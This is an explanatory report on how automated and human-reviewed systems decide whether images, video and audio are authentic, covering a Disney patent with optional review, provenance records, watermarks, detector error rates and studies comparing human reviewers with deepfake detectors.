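# Automated and human-reviewed decisions on whether media is authentic, and where the human operator should sit

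## What makes an authenticity decision automated, and in what sense can a human be optional?

An authenticity determination is a decision on whether an image, video or sound recording is what someone presents it as. Newsrooms, broadcasters, courts and social media platforms make these decisions, and software now does part of the work. A typical detector gives each item a numerical score. A threshold, which somebody has to choose, then turns the score into a category such as "authentic" or "fake", which is the machine's verdict. The detector's errors are false positives, which are authentic items labelled fake, and false negatives, which are fake items labelled authentic.

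Under full automation, the software acts on its own verdict by blocking the upload, attaching a label or clearing the clip for broadcast, and no person takes part in that case. Other systems have an operator, sometimes called an administrator or reviewer, who can confirm or overturn the verdict. Review is mandatory if the verdict has no effect until the operator decides, and optional if the operator may review it but the system proceeds without them when they don't. If the operator is off sick, for example, the item waits only if review is mandatory.

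### A patent with an optional reviewer

*Authenticity assessment of modified content* (Arana, Drake and colleagues, 2021), a US patent owned by Disney (number 10,951,958), explicitly describes human review as optional. Its system checks edited video, audio or photographs for unauthorised changes. Disney filed the application in January 2020, and the patent office granted it in March 2021. The inventors worry that subtly altered or wholly fake footage might be broadcast by accident, in breach of a contract or regulation, which could leave the owner or distributor in legal trouble.

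The example involves four people. The first shoots the original footage. The second is an authorised editor who holds a private key, a secret code that identifies its holder. Whenever this editor changes the footage, a description of the change goes to a secure ledger, such as a blockchain. The third person obtains the edited version and changes it again without permission or a ledger entry. The fourth receives the result and cannot tell which changes had permission.

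That fourth person uploads the file, and the software first separates altered segments from untouched ones. It can do this by comparing a hash of each segment, a short string that changes if the data change, with the hash stored alongside the original. (*Content authentication based on intrinsic attributes* (Arana, Farre Guiu and colleagues, 2024), a separate patent with the same filing date, describes the method the system relies on to establish the original.) The software then checks each alteration, either against the history in the ledger or with hashes that can also cover the editor's identity, the device, the editing program, the date and the place. It treats an alteration as likely authentic if the data match the stored record, and as "unverified and consequently likely inauthentic" if there is no record.

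The output is a heat map laid along the clip's timeline. In the example, three of the clip's six segments stay white because nobody has altered them. The first, which contains the authorised edit, turns green to show that it is safe to broadcast, and the fourth and fifth, which contain the unrecorded edit, turn red as a caution. Each assessment can also carry a confidence score from 0 to 100, here 90 for the green segment and 80 for the red ones. The 80 estimates how accurate the assessment "likely inauthentic" is, and it can be high simply because no authentication data came with the edit. An honest editor whose software failed to write the record would presumably get the same red segments and a similar score. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton report on trust in news media, describes a similar failure at a news organisation whose photo-ingestion software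 at first stripped out the provenance records, the signed data on a file's origin and edits.

In another version of the Disney heat map that Arana and colleagues describe, the colour shows how much a segment has been edited, so a reviewer could see red on a heavy but fully authorised edit.

The patent's claims assign both finding the changes and assessing them to a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. Using one here is a little odd, since comparing two hashes is exact and requires no learning. A trained model seems more useful for another idea in the patent, learning which devices and programs each editor normally uses and flagging large departures as suspicious.

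The inventors call a process "automated" if it can run without any person, even an administrator, taking part. In some versions, an operator or administrator may review the determinations, but "that human involvement is optional".

The remark that human involvement is optional may reflect a lawyer's wish for breadth as much as an engineer's view of how the system should run. The claims, the numbered paragraphs that define what a patent legally covers, don't mention a reviewer. Claim 1 ends when the software outputs its evaluation for display on a screen. Somebody presumably reads that screen, but the claims don't specify what that person does next. As is usual in US patents, the claims are also open-ended. They list what the system must include, so a rival who added a compulsory reviewer to the same machinery would probably still fall within them. The patent's being granted is also no evidence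 that Disney built or used the system.

### What "authentic" means

Arana and colleagues consider content authentic if nobody has modified it, or if only authorized people have. This test of permission suits a studio that wants to know whether a cut of its own film is the approved one.

Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* starts from another question, whether a camera or microphone captured the content or AI tools generated or modified it. Schellmann and colleagues use a third standard, close to the one in the US Federal Rules of Evidence, where a party must offer enough evidence "that the item is what the proponent claims it is". They also distinguish authentication from verification, which means establishing that the facts are right. In their example, an investigator may establish that a photograph of a missile remnant outside a school in Israel is real and still not know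 whether the object is a fragment of an Iranian missile. Reporters had to ask weapons experts to find that out.

The tests can disagree about the same item, as some invented cases show.

| Item | Free of unauthorised editing? | Free of AI generation? | From the stated time and place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explosion that a studio's own artists made with AI for a film | Yes | No | Makes no such claim |
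| A news clip that a viewer cropped without permission | No | Yes | Yes |
| An untouched photograph of an old flood, posted as today's | Yes | Yes | No |
| An untouched recording of a politician telling a lie | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last item passes every test but still conveys something untrue. An authenticity system's error rate therefore means little until its maker states which test the system applies. A human reviewer also needs to know which test applies, or they may overturn a correct verdict of unauthorised editing because the clip is plainly not AI-made.

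### What "automated" means

The patent's definition depends on whether the system needs a person. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design guidance from the US aviation regulator, instead defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human used to carry out. This definition applies to each function separately, so a newsroom could automate the search for edits and still have a person decide whether to publish.

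European data protection law focuses on the individual decision. *When is a decision automated*, a legal taxonomy, traces much of the protection to the concept of a "solely automated" decision in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, equates "solely automated" with having no meaningful human intervention.

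The patent's definition and the legal one can give opposite answers. If an administrator at a broadcaster carefully checks every verdict, but the system would run without anyone, the process is automated in the patent's sense because it does not require the administrator. The decisions are still not solely automated in the legal sense. If a clerk must click "approve" before anything happens, and always does so within a second, the process requires a human user and so falls outside the patent's definition, though a regulator might well treat the decisions as automated. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, has warned against assuming that human supervision means a decision is not automated. This is one of the common myths listed in *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Systems* (2025), the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary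 of the supervisor's report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

Automation can also be partial. The European Commission's *API and Schema* specifies how online platforms report their content moderation decisions to an EU database, with separate fields for automated detection and automated decision. The sample entry gives "No" for the first and "partially" for the second, and lists the source as a trusted flagger, an outside body with a recognised role in reporting illegal content. This means that people found the item and software helped decide what to do about it.

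### Where an operator can sit

Arana and colleagues do not specify whether their administrator reviews a determination before or after it takes effect, which cases the administrator sees, or whether any determination can be overturned at that stage. Which errors a person can still correct depends on these details. An operator can occupy any of at least six positions, and one system may use several.

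The earliest human choice comes before any item arrives, when someone sets the threshold. Raising it makes the machine call fewer authentic items fake but miss more fakes, and lowering it does the reverse. The threshold changes the balance of errors across all future items, but it can't be used to correct the result for a particular one. A fake that scores lower than most genuine photographs will get through at any sensible setting. In the Disney design, the comparable choice is who gets a private key. Since an authorised edit counts as authentic by definition, a deceptive edit by a key holder would be marked green, and checking it against the ledger would not expose it.

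A person can also judge each item independently, without seeing the machine's verdict, after which a rule combines the two judgments. Independent review can reveal both missed fakes and wrongful flags, but the rule determines which of these errors the system corrects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine misses 10% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of authentic items, that the reviewer misses 20% and wrongly flags 10%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If a "fake" verdict from either one is enough, the pair misses 2% of fakes but wrongly flags 14.5% of authentic items. If both must agree on "fake", wrongful flags fall to 0.5% but missed fakes rise to 28%. Both rules require a person to review every item.

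Under mandatory review, the operator approves each verdict before it takes effect. The operator can usually see the verdict, which makes this advised review. The operator can stop both kinds of error before they do harm, provided that "authentic" verdicts are reviewed too. If the queue holds only flagged items, the operator can clear the wrongly flagged ones but never sees the missed fakes. The operator also has to be willing to disagree with the machine. People often follow a machine's output when it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

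Deferral needs less labour because the machine decides most cases and passes the rest to a person under some rule, often one based on confidence. The operator can correct mistakes of either kind in the cases passed on, but under a confidence rule never sees the mistakes the machine makes with high confidence. In the Disney example, a rule that sent every assessment with a confidence score below 70 to an administrator would send none, and the red segments would stay red even if their only fault was a lost record. Most systems cannot accurately assess their own limits, so they may keep a case that they should have passed on. Fox Rothschild's list of myths from the EDPS report includes the belief that systems reliably hand control to humans in unusual situations.

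Some organisations have a human operator review automated decisions only after someone complains. This mostly catches false positives, because a photographer whose genuine picture is removed has a reason to complain. A fake that passes as genuine draws a complaint only if the person it depicts or a sceptical viewer finds out and can use the complaints procedure. By the time the operator reviews a decision, it has already had its effect, so a genuine video may be restored only after the two days in which it was news.

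Finally, an auditor checks a sample of past verdicts. If the sample includes items judged authentic as well as items judged fake, and the auditor can find out whether they are authentic, the audit gives an estimate of both error rates. An audit of flagged items alone can't show how many fakes the machine missed. Audits correct very few individual cases, since an auditor who checks one item in a hundred leaves the other ninety-nine unchanged. They are useful when somebody acts on the results by moving the threshold or repairing the detector.

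### Four meanings of "optional"

Calling review optional leaves out whose option it is.

The vendor may be the one who decides that a human is optional, by designing a product that works without a reviewer and perhaps has no screen for one. This is the most natural reading of the Disney patent, which describes an operator in "some implementations" but does not require one in its claims. A customer could still add a review step, but otherwise every verdict goes unreviewed.

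In a second arrangement, the product supports human review but the deploying organisation can switch it off. A platform might do this for low-risk material, or during an election week when staff can't keep up with uploads. The unreviewed cases then come in blocks, and an election week is a particularly bad time for that. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, accepts lighter oversight for lower-risk processing. It also says organisations should define and document their oversight in all cases, which would at least show when review had been switched off.

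The choice may instead fall to the individual reviewer, who may skip cases in a queue. When a tired reviewer skips cases, fakes get through if the system labels skipped items "authentic" by default, and genuine footage is held back if it withholds them. Records can also mislead, since an organisation may report that all its verdicts were available for human review when its staff opened only one in twenty.

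In the fourth sense of "optional", a person reviews the decision only if the affected party asks. The organisation cannot refuse, so the review is hardly optional for it, but the system acts first and most cases will never reach a person. Whether a case does depends on whether the affected party learns of the verdict, knows that they can object and has the time. The system in the Disney patent reports to the person who submitted the file, and the patent describes no way for an editor whose work is marked red to request a review.

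A buyer told that a detector has "optional human review" would benefit from asking which of these the seller means. The first two allow a system to run with no reviewers on staff, but the other two require someone to be available.

### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their manipulators, sets out a ten-level scale for dividing work between people and machines, from fully manual to fully automatic. At level five the computer acts only if the human approves, which is mandatory review. At level six it tells the human in time for them to veto the action, at level seven it acts and always reports afterwards, and at level eight it reports only if asked. Disney's optional administrator could be at level six, seven or eight. The scale describes one operator and one machine,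 so it leaves out the person whose video the machine has taken down.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaced the single ladder with four kinds of function, each of which can be anywhere between manual and automatic: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. The paper's first criterion for judging a design is its effect on human performance, followed by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of its errors, among others. In the patent's example, a person submits the file, and the software analyses it and selects the colour. The claims don't cover carrying out the decision, since whoever reads the screen decides what goes on air. A broadcaster could make red segments trigger an automatic block without changing the detector. The administrator's review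 would still be optional, but if it were skipped, no one else would check a wrong verdict before it took effect.

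## How does a machine reach a verdict, and how often is it wrong?

The Disney system compares a file with stored records. Most products sold as "deepfake detectors" have no such records and examine only the file. Authenticity systems draw on four sources of evidence: a trained detector's score, a signed provenance record, an invisible watermark, and comparison with a known original. Any of them can give a positive, negative or empty result, and people easily mistake an empty result for "authentic".

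### Trained detectors

Developers build a trained detector by giving a neural network a large collection of correctly labeled real and AI-made items. The network adjusts its internal settings until its outputs fit the labels, then gives each new item a score, usually a percentage. It relies on whatever statistical traces happened to separate the two groups, such as an odd noise pattern or an unnaturally smooth texture, rather than on rules someone wrote for what a fake looks like. Even its developers may not know which traces it uses.

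A high score means that the item resembles the fakes in the training collection more than the real items. The score alone doesn't show which part is synthetic or whether the change matters, though some products also highlight a suspicious region. A low score may mean that the item is authentic, that it comes from a generator the developers had no samples of, or that somebody compressed or filtered it until the traces faded. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist who works on deepfake detection, told the *Columbia Journalism Review* that detectors "become out of date if they haven't seen new data types" in training. An empty result usually means that the tool can't read the file, which is a common problem with video. New York Times reporters tried more than a dozen detectors and chatbots for *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026), and only a few could analyse video.

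### Signed provenance records

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. A camera, editing program or AI generator that follows the standard gives each file a "manifest" listing its source device or program and any edits. The manifest also holds a hash of the content and is signed with a private key, so any later change to the manifest invalidates the signature.

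*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft's full technical report on these methods, describes how software checks such a record. The software first looks for a signed manifest in the file. It then validates the signature, which includes checking that the signer's certificate is on a list of trusted signers. Finally, it recomputes the content's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. The check uses no score or threshold, and changing a single pixel makes the comparison fail.

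If every step succeeds, the content and the manifest are exactly as the signer left them. The manifest may still be false, because a signer can sign a false statement. How far to trust it depends partly on where it was signed. A company that signs on its own servers controls both the signing program and the key. The owner of a PC can usually modify any program on it, including the one that writes manifests, so a signature made there deserves much less trust. Young and colleagues conclude that conventional offline cameras can't support high confidence either, unless manufacturers build protected hardware into them.

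If the hashes differ, the file has changed since signing, possibly for an innocent reason. If there is no manifest, the check establishes nothing. Screenshots don't preserve the manifest, some social media sites remove it during upload, and most files never had one. Young and colleagues expect most files to lack a manifest until the standard spreads. They think that once it has spread, people may distrust any file without one, which would hurt witnesses who film human rights abuses on ordinary phones.

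### Invisible watermarks

A watermarking program changes pixels or sound samples very slightly, in a pattern that people don't notice but a matching detector can find. Google's version is called SynthID. Because the pattern is in the image or sound itself, it can survive handling that would remove a manifest. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes a hoax image of the US senator Mitch McConnell that circulated in summer 2026. The detector still found the mark after people had taken screenshots of the image and shared them on several platforms.

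Finding a watermark is strong evidence that a participating company's AI made or edited the item. It doesn't show how much the AI did, so a retouched news photograph and an invented scene can give the same result. Young and colleagues also note that watermark detection is probabilistic, and that a forger who worked out the algorithm could put the mark on a genuine photograph.

Failing to find a watermark establishes much less. Google's public checking site, SynthID.com, opened in October 2026 and covers only tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao (Novak, 2026, *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*). Novak uploaded an image made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. The site detected no SynthID mark and reported that a partner's AI was unlikely to have made the image, but that a non-partner's might have. This was accurate, but a hurried reader could easily take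 it to mean that the image was real.

A watermark can also be missing because someone has damaged it. In July 2026, Meta previewed a detector for its own AI images. Meta said on its website that the detector could recognise them even after cropping, according to The News International's *Meta AI detector fails to spot its own cropped images* (2026). A Reuters analysis by Vyas and Davis (2026), *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own*, found that cropping made the detector miss some.

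*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) measured both kinds of error for openly licensed tools. The researchers watermarked images with a program called TrustMark, altered them in various ways and tried to read the marks back. The decoder recovered the right key from 62% of the altered images. It also returned a valid-looking key for 2.71% of 18,000 altered images that had never carried a watermark. Checking each key against a register would presumably reject many of these, but the researchers did not test that. False alarms were far rarer for the audio watermark they tried, at one in 8,400. Error rates for SynthID may be different.

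### Comparison with a known original

To compare an item with an original, software first has to find the original. It computes a short code called a fingerprint and searches a database for a match. Unlike an exact hash, a fingerprint stays the same or nearly the same when somebody resizes or compresses the item.

*System and Method for Identifying Altered Content* (Yen, 2023), a European patent owned by the media technology company Rovi Guides, describes a system that also rates how much the differences matter. The system lines up the unverified video with a reference at a "root frame", such as the first shot of a speaker at a podium, and compares the frames that follow. If they all match, the video counts as verified. In one example, the words "GO VOTE!" in the picture have been changed to "DON'T VOTE!". The system can measure how much of the frame has changed and check whether the data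 attached to the file mark the object as important. It then shows the viewer a veracity score of 33%.

For sound, Yen's system relies heavily on where the differences fall. It treats short mismatches in the middle of a recording as signs of deception, but long ones at the beginning and end as signs of a new introduction and conclusion, which it may leave unflagged. If nothing matches, it may treat the recording as a remix, dub or parody and give it a high score or none. Inferring an intention to deceive from the size and position of a change could go badly wrong. For example, if someone replaced a politician's entire speech with a cloned voice, the system might treat the result as a dub.

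If an item fully matches a reference, the two are the same, so the item is only as authentic as the reference. A mismatch shows a difference, which may be harmless. Finding no reference proves nothing, and a scene generated entirely by AI has no original to find. Two different pictures sometimes produce the same fingerprint, which causes a false match. Young and colleagues recommend that a person check potential matches.

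Combining a watermark with a fingerprint identifies fewer images than one might hope, because alterations that defeat one method often defeat the other. In the *Soft Bindings* benchmark, a fingerprint identified 61% of the altered images and the watermark 62%. If their failures had been unrelated, at least one of the two should have worked on about 85%. At least one worked on 69%, or 78% with a different fingerprint.

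### What a machine can authenticate with high confidence

Young and colleagues considered an image that a company generates on its own secure servers, signs and watermarks, and whose fingerprint it keeps on file. They listed 60 combinations of results that a later check of the manifest, watermark and fingerprint could produce, given known attacks and errors. Only 20 gave high confidence. In those, either the manifest was still in the file and passed every step, or it was missing but the watermark led to a stored copy whose hash matched the file.

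Both routes end in an exact match, which neither a watermark nor a fingerprint can provide alone. The second route works for a file that has lost its manifest, but not if somebody has also cropped or compressed the file, because the hash would no longer match. Young and colleagues put a file with only a matching fingerprint in the lowest confidence category, as a "possible match" that a person has to review. They suggest that public checking tools show only high-confidence results and that companies make the weaker signals available to forensic investigators.

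High confidence here means that a known signer produced exactly this file. These methods can provide it only if the maker cooperated, so they are far better at confirming an honest source than at exposing a dishonest one.

The report also warns of "reversal" attacks, which make authentic media appear synthetic or synthetic media appear authentic. Some don't require breaking the technology. For example, a record may accurately show that someone used AI on part of a photograph, but a carelessly designed label can lead viewers to dismiss the whole picture. Young and colleagues recommend showing where the edits are, with a thumbnail of the earlier version where possible, and keeping the list of trusted signers up to date.

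### From a score to a verdict

Most media has no valid signature, so the verdict often depends on a detector's score. If the threshold is 50, an operator who sees only the word "fake" can't tell a clip that scored 62 from one that scored 99.

If the score is a true probability, decision theory gives a rule for setting the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the item is fake, *a* the harm from a false positive and *b* the harm from a false negative. Flagging the item has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *a*, and passing it has an expected harm of *p* × *b*, so flagging does less expected harm when *p* is greater than *a* / (*a* + *b*). A broadcaster that considers suppressing a genuine clip nine times as bad as airing a fake should flag only items above 90%, while a platform with the opposite priorities should flag everything above 10%.

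The rule only works if the detector is well calibrated, meaning that, for example, 80% of the items it scores as 80% likely to be fake are fake. A detector can score most fakes above most authentic items and still be poorly calibrated. Yen's veracity score of 33% describes how serious an alteration is, so it isn't a probability.

Detectors' percentages don't all measure the same thing. *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) tested two image detectors, DecopyAI and FaceOnLive, that give the estimated chance that an image is fake. A third, Bitmind, gives its confidence in its own verdict, so a high number can accompany the verdict "real". Confidence sometimes remained high when the tools missed a fake, so a user couldn't pick out the mistakes by looking for low numbers. CJR's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection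 in 2025* (2025) discusses a photograph that a tool rates "70 percent human" and "30 percent artificial". A reporter learns very little from this rating about which elements were altered or whether the picture's meaning changed.

Calibration can also fail when a detector is used in a new setting. Suppose half the items in the developers' test set were fake, as were 90% of the items that scored 90. On a platform where only 1% of uploads are fake and nothing else differs, about one in twelve items scoring 90 would be fake.

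### When fakes are rare

The base rate, the share of fakes among all the items checked, has a large effect on how often a flag is right. For example, a platform might check one million items a day, of which 1% are fake, using a detector that catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the authentic items.

| | Flagged as fake | Passed as authentic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake items | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
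| Authentic items | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 29,300 | 970,700 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 32% of the flags are right, even though the detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags only 2% of authentic items. Authentic items outnumber fakes 99 to 1, so there are about twice as many false flags as correct ones. An "authentic" verdict is right more than 99.9% of the time, mostly because 99% of all items are authentic anyway.

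Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The detector classifies about 98% of the items correctly, but a program that labeled every item authentic would score 99% and catch no fakes.

A flag from this detector multiplies the odds that an item is fake by 47.5, which is 95% divided by 2%. On the platform, this raises the odds from 1:99 to roughly 1:2. A fact-checking desk starts with much higher odds, because people send it things that already look suspicious. According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of what the British fact-checking charity checks. If a quarter of the items in a queue were fake, about 94% of the same detector's flags would be right. In a vendor's test on a collection that was half fake, 98% would be right.

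For 90% of its flags on the platform to be correct, the detector would have to cut its false positive rate from 2% to about 0.1% without missing more fakes. Dividing the 29,300 daily flags among reviewers is a separate problem.

### Detectors outside the laboratory

The 95% in the example is roughly what good detectors achieve in favourable conditions. Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's proprietary detectors could reach about 95% accuracy when the generator is known and nobody has tried to fool them. They cite much lower figures for off-the-shelf tools, and research in which deliberate attacks reduced the share of deepfakes caught to below 70%, and in some cases below 30%. They also describe a paradox in which people trust a detector more as it improves, so its remaining misses can do more damage.

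Detectors have long performed poorly on unfamiliar material. The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s 2025 guide cites a 2023 review of audio detectors, which found that they performed much worse on recordings from outside their training datasets. The 2026 tests show the same weakness in image tools.

In a study by Rettinger and colleagues, two investigators with law enforcement experience tested six free tools. Three are automated classifiers, which return a verdict and a percentage. The other three are forensic platforms, which look for traces of editing such as uneven compression, inconsistent noise or patches copied from elsewhere in the picture. These platforms produce overlays and maps, which an investigator had to turn into a verdict. The investigators ran the classifiers on 150 images, 90 of them fake, and the forensic platforms on a different set of 100, 63 of them fake.

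| Tool | Type | Fakes caught | Real images passed as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensically | Forensic platform | 83% | 70% |
| FotoForensics | Forensic platform | 84% | 57% |
| InVID & WeVerify | Forensic platform | 87% | 38% |
| FaceOnLive | Classifier | 70% | 92% |
| Bitmind | Classifier | 52% | 92% |
| DecopyAI | Classifier | 48% | 93% |

The forensic platforms caught most fakes but also flagged many real pictures as suspicious. One flagged the repeating texture of a building as copying, and another flagged a brightly coloured object against a contrasting background. Some of the real photographs had ordinary edits, which probably made this test harder. The classifiers rarely labelled a real image as fake but missed 30% to 52% of the fakes. An investigator who looked at the same 150 images without any tool judged 94% correctly.

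The classifiers' results also depended heavily on which program had made the fake. DecopyAI detected all ten images from one generator, StyleGAN3, but only one of ten from another, StarGAN2. All three classifiers missed all ten images from HeyGen, a commercial service that makes synthetic presenters. Ten images is a small sample, but trying a second or third classifier would not have helped a user check any of these HeyGen images.

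FaceOnLive, the most accurate of the six detectors, wrongly flagged 8% of real images. If 1% of images were fake, only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

The New York Times ran more than 1,000 scans and found that detectors did better on real images than on fake ones. Many detectors quickly spotted a simple AI picture of two people laughing, though ChatGPT failed to recognise it moments after creating it. The detectors had more trouble with an AI image of an invented seaside port, perhaps because some of them had trained mainly on faces. Most also missed AI edits to real photographs. Audio results were better. Seven of the tools could check sound, and the best two identified AI voices and music even after heavy alteration.

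News photographs are hard to judge because they often combine low resolution, smoke, blur and harsh light. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026), an audit by the news-rating company NewsGuard, tested five detectors on 15 authentic photographs related to the Iran war and counted any score of 50% or more as a "fake" verdict. Ten of the 75 verdicts (13%) were wrong. ScamAI called six of the 15 photographs fake, ZeroGPT three and AI or Not one. Hive and Sightengine made no mistakes, but a perfect result on only 15 photographs is compatible with a true error rate as high as 18%.

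The auditors then used AI to change what each photograph showed, for example by adding a missile strike. Hive and Sightengine, which had produced no false positives, did worst on these, with Sightengine catching only five of 15. AI or Not caught all 15, but it also labelled as AI-generated 87% of the copies in which an AI had only improved the lighting and blurred the background. Whether that is an error depends on what the tool is supposed to test for. ScamAI's co-founder told the auditors that any AI filter counts as manipulation, while Sightengine's founder described its basic model as one for wholly synthetic or heavily edited images. At least one tool gave a different verdict from the others on 35 of the 45 pictures, which isn't surprising given such differences.

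### Wrong verdicts on news images

During the same war, the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video from a café to counter rumours of his death. Social media users ran it through Hive, which scored it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and shared the result as proof that he had been killed. Blachez and colleagues report that comparison with other footage of the café confirmed that the video was authentic. A filter or light edit had apparently blurred the background. Avoiding this error would have required a threshold above 96.9%, which would let a great many fakes through.

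Watermark detectors can make the same kind of mistake. Full Fact (2026) found that Google's SynthID detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, though the people who posted them said they weren't. Young and colleagues mention that some photo apps apply AI touch-ups without the user realising, so the posters may have been mistaken. But Google later updated the tool, which suggests that it found something to fix.

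The opposite error happened with an altered photograph of a woman arrested in Minneapolis, which the White House posted in January 2026. Most of the detectors that The New York Times tried classified it as real. Google's chatbot, Gemini, can check for SynthID marks, but it gave The Intercept (2026) three conflicting answers. It first answered that the picture contained markers of manipulation with Google's AI, then that it was authentic, and finally that Google's AI had not made it.

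A wrong answer of this sort can come from the chatbot that reports the result, even when the watermark detector is working properly. In *Warning*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Schenk (2026) describes uploading a real file and an AI-made one to Gemini in the same chat, in both orders, and asking about each. Every time, Gemini repeated its result for the first file when asked about the second. It therefore reported no watermark in an AI-made video uploaded after a real photograph, and reported one in a real video uploaded after an AI image. Google announced a fix on 16 July 2026. Until then, anyone who checked a batch of pictures in one conversation could have received a series of wrong verdicts.

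Chatbots also mix invented details into their detection results. Novak gave Gemini an AI-made picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Gemini correctly answered that AI had generated or edited the image. But it added that the original photograph, without Grimace, was taken at a Florida golf club in March 2024. Novak could find no such photograph.

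Without a watermark to check, a chatbot may have to judge a picture mostly by how plausible it looks and what people have written about it. When Novak's publication, Gizmodo, asked Grok about a fake image of Elon Musk balancing silverware at a White House state dinner, Grok identified it as authentic. AFP (2025) found that Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot had both identified an AI image of a protest as genuine, although Gemini's own model had made it. Full Fact counted 39 major errors in the first five months of a trial in which it asked chatbots about false claims circulating online. For instance, most of the models mistook an AI-generated picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight for a real photo. Some chatbots gave the right answer a few days later, often citing an article in which Full Fact's staff had checked the claim.

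## Are human reviewers better than the machine?

A human reviewer improves on a detector only by being right in some of the cases where the detector is wrong. Researchers have mostly studied this by having people and detectors judge the same items separately. The participants usually have no professional training, see only the file and know that some items are fake, so the results apply better to a newly hired moderator than to a forensic specialist.

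*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 56 papers, found that people did little better than chance. It also found that people have more difficulty identifying manipulated videos than authentic ones, according to a summary in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro, 2026).

The average covers very different experiments. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) reviewed 40 studies from a search that ended in December 2023. People did better than AI models in some studies and worse in others. Generators and detectors have both changed a lot since that search, so these studies are now mostly of historical interest.

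### People and detectors on the same videos

In early 2025, a US judge asked researchers at Northwestern University to make a deepfake of him chopping wood. Detectors couldn't classify the video correctly. The camera moved and zoomed, and the judge's face was often small or partly hidden, whereas the videos in standard test collections mostly show well-lit people facing the camera. The researchers suspected detectors would do badly on ordinary footage.

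Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, compared 200 people with 95 detectors on two sets of 1,000 videos. Half the videos in each set were fake. The first set came from DF40, a standard benchmark built from YouTube footage. For the second, volunteers filmed themselves at home on their own phones and similar devices, doing things like drinking coffee or opening a closet, and the researchers swapped faces using five publicly available programs. A hundred people recruited online judged each set, each rating 60 clips of about 30 seconds on a five-point scale from "definitely a deepfake" to "definitely authentic". The detectors came from 32 published designs, nearly all of them trained three times on different datasets.

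| | Benchmark videos | Phone videos |
|---|---|---|
| One person, on average | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| One detector, on average | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| People pooled | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| Detectors pooled | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| People and detectors pooled | 94.1% | 92.4% |

The average person beat the average detector on both sets, but a buyer can choose a detector that is better than average. On the benchmark, the detectors' accuracy had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so the best of them probably did better than most people. About a third of the detectors had also trained on a separate part of the same benchmark. Choosing a better detector would help less with the phone videos, where the standard deviation was only 4 points. Even a detector two standard deviations above the average would have been right on them about 62% of the time.

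Accuracy also varied widely between people. On the benchmark, the worst quarter of participants scored between 30% and 68%, and the best quarter between 81% and 98%. Age, comfort with technology, experience of deepfakes and confidence beforehand did not reliably predict who would do well. To find good reviewers, an employer would probably have to test applicants on items with known answers.

### What pooling adds

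Postiglione and colleagues averaged the judgments, giving more weight to judges who had been accurate on other videos. To combine human and machine judgments, they gave half the weight to the human group and half to the detectors.

On the benchmark, the combination was better than either group alone. On the phone videos, it did no better than the people alone (92.4% against 92.8%). This isn't surprising, since half the weight went to a group of detectors that was right only 60.7% of the time. A rule that weighted the groups by their accuracy would have given the people much more weight.

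The researchers also counted confident mistakes, which were pooled scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, that were off by more than 0.7. Across both sets, people made 27, 22 of them fakes they took for real. The detectors made eight, all of them real videos flagged as fake. No video caused a confident mistake in both groups. This suggests that people and detectors have different weaknesses, though eight machine errors are too few to establish a general pattern.

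The combined group made no confident mistakes, partly because its scores are averages. An average of two scores can be off by more than 0.7 only if both scores are off by more than 0.4. When one group is confidently wrong and the other is roughly right, averaging often makes the mistake less confident without correcting it. The combined group still misjudged about 6% of the benchmark videos and 8% of the phone videos.

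Several differences limit how directly these numbers apply to a platform or newsroom. The detectors were academic models, not the commercial products that The New York Times and NewsGuard tested. The fake phone videos were all face swaps, with no fully generated scenes. Half the items were fake, a far higher share than a platform would see, and participants knew to look for fakes. The pooled human scores required roughly six to eight people per video, but a moderator usually works alone, and the average individual misjudged more than one phone video in five.

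### Why other tests give different answers

In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that whether people or detectors did better depended on the medium. In their first study, 2,203 students each rated 200 still images of faces, half of them photographs and half made with Nvidia's face generator, StyleGAN2. The better of two detectors was right 97% of the time. The students were right 49% of the time, mostly because they judged 69% of the fake faces to be real. The researchers had removed generated faces with visible flaws, which made the task harder for people.

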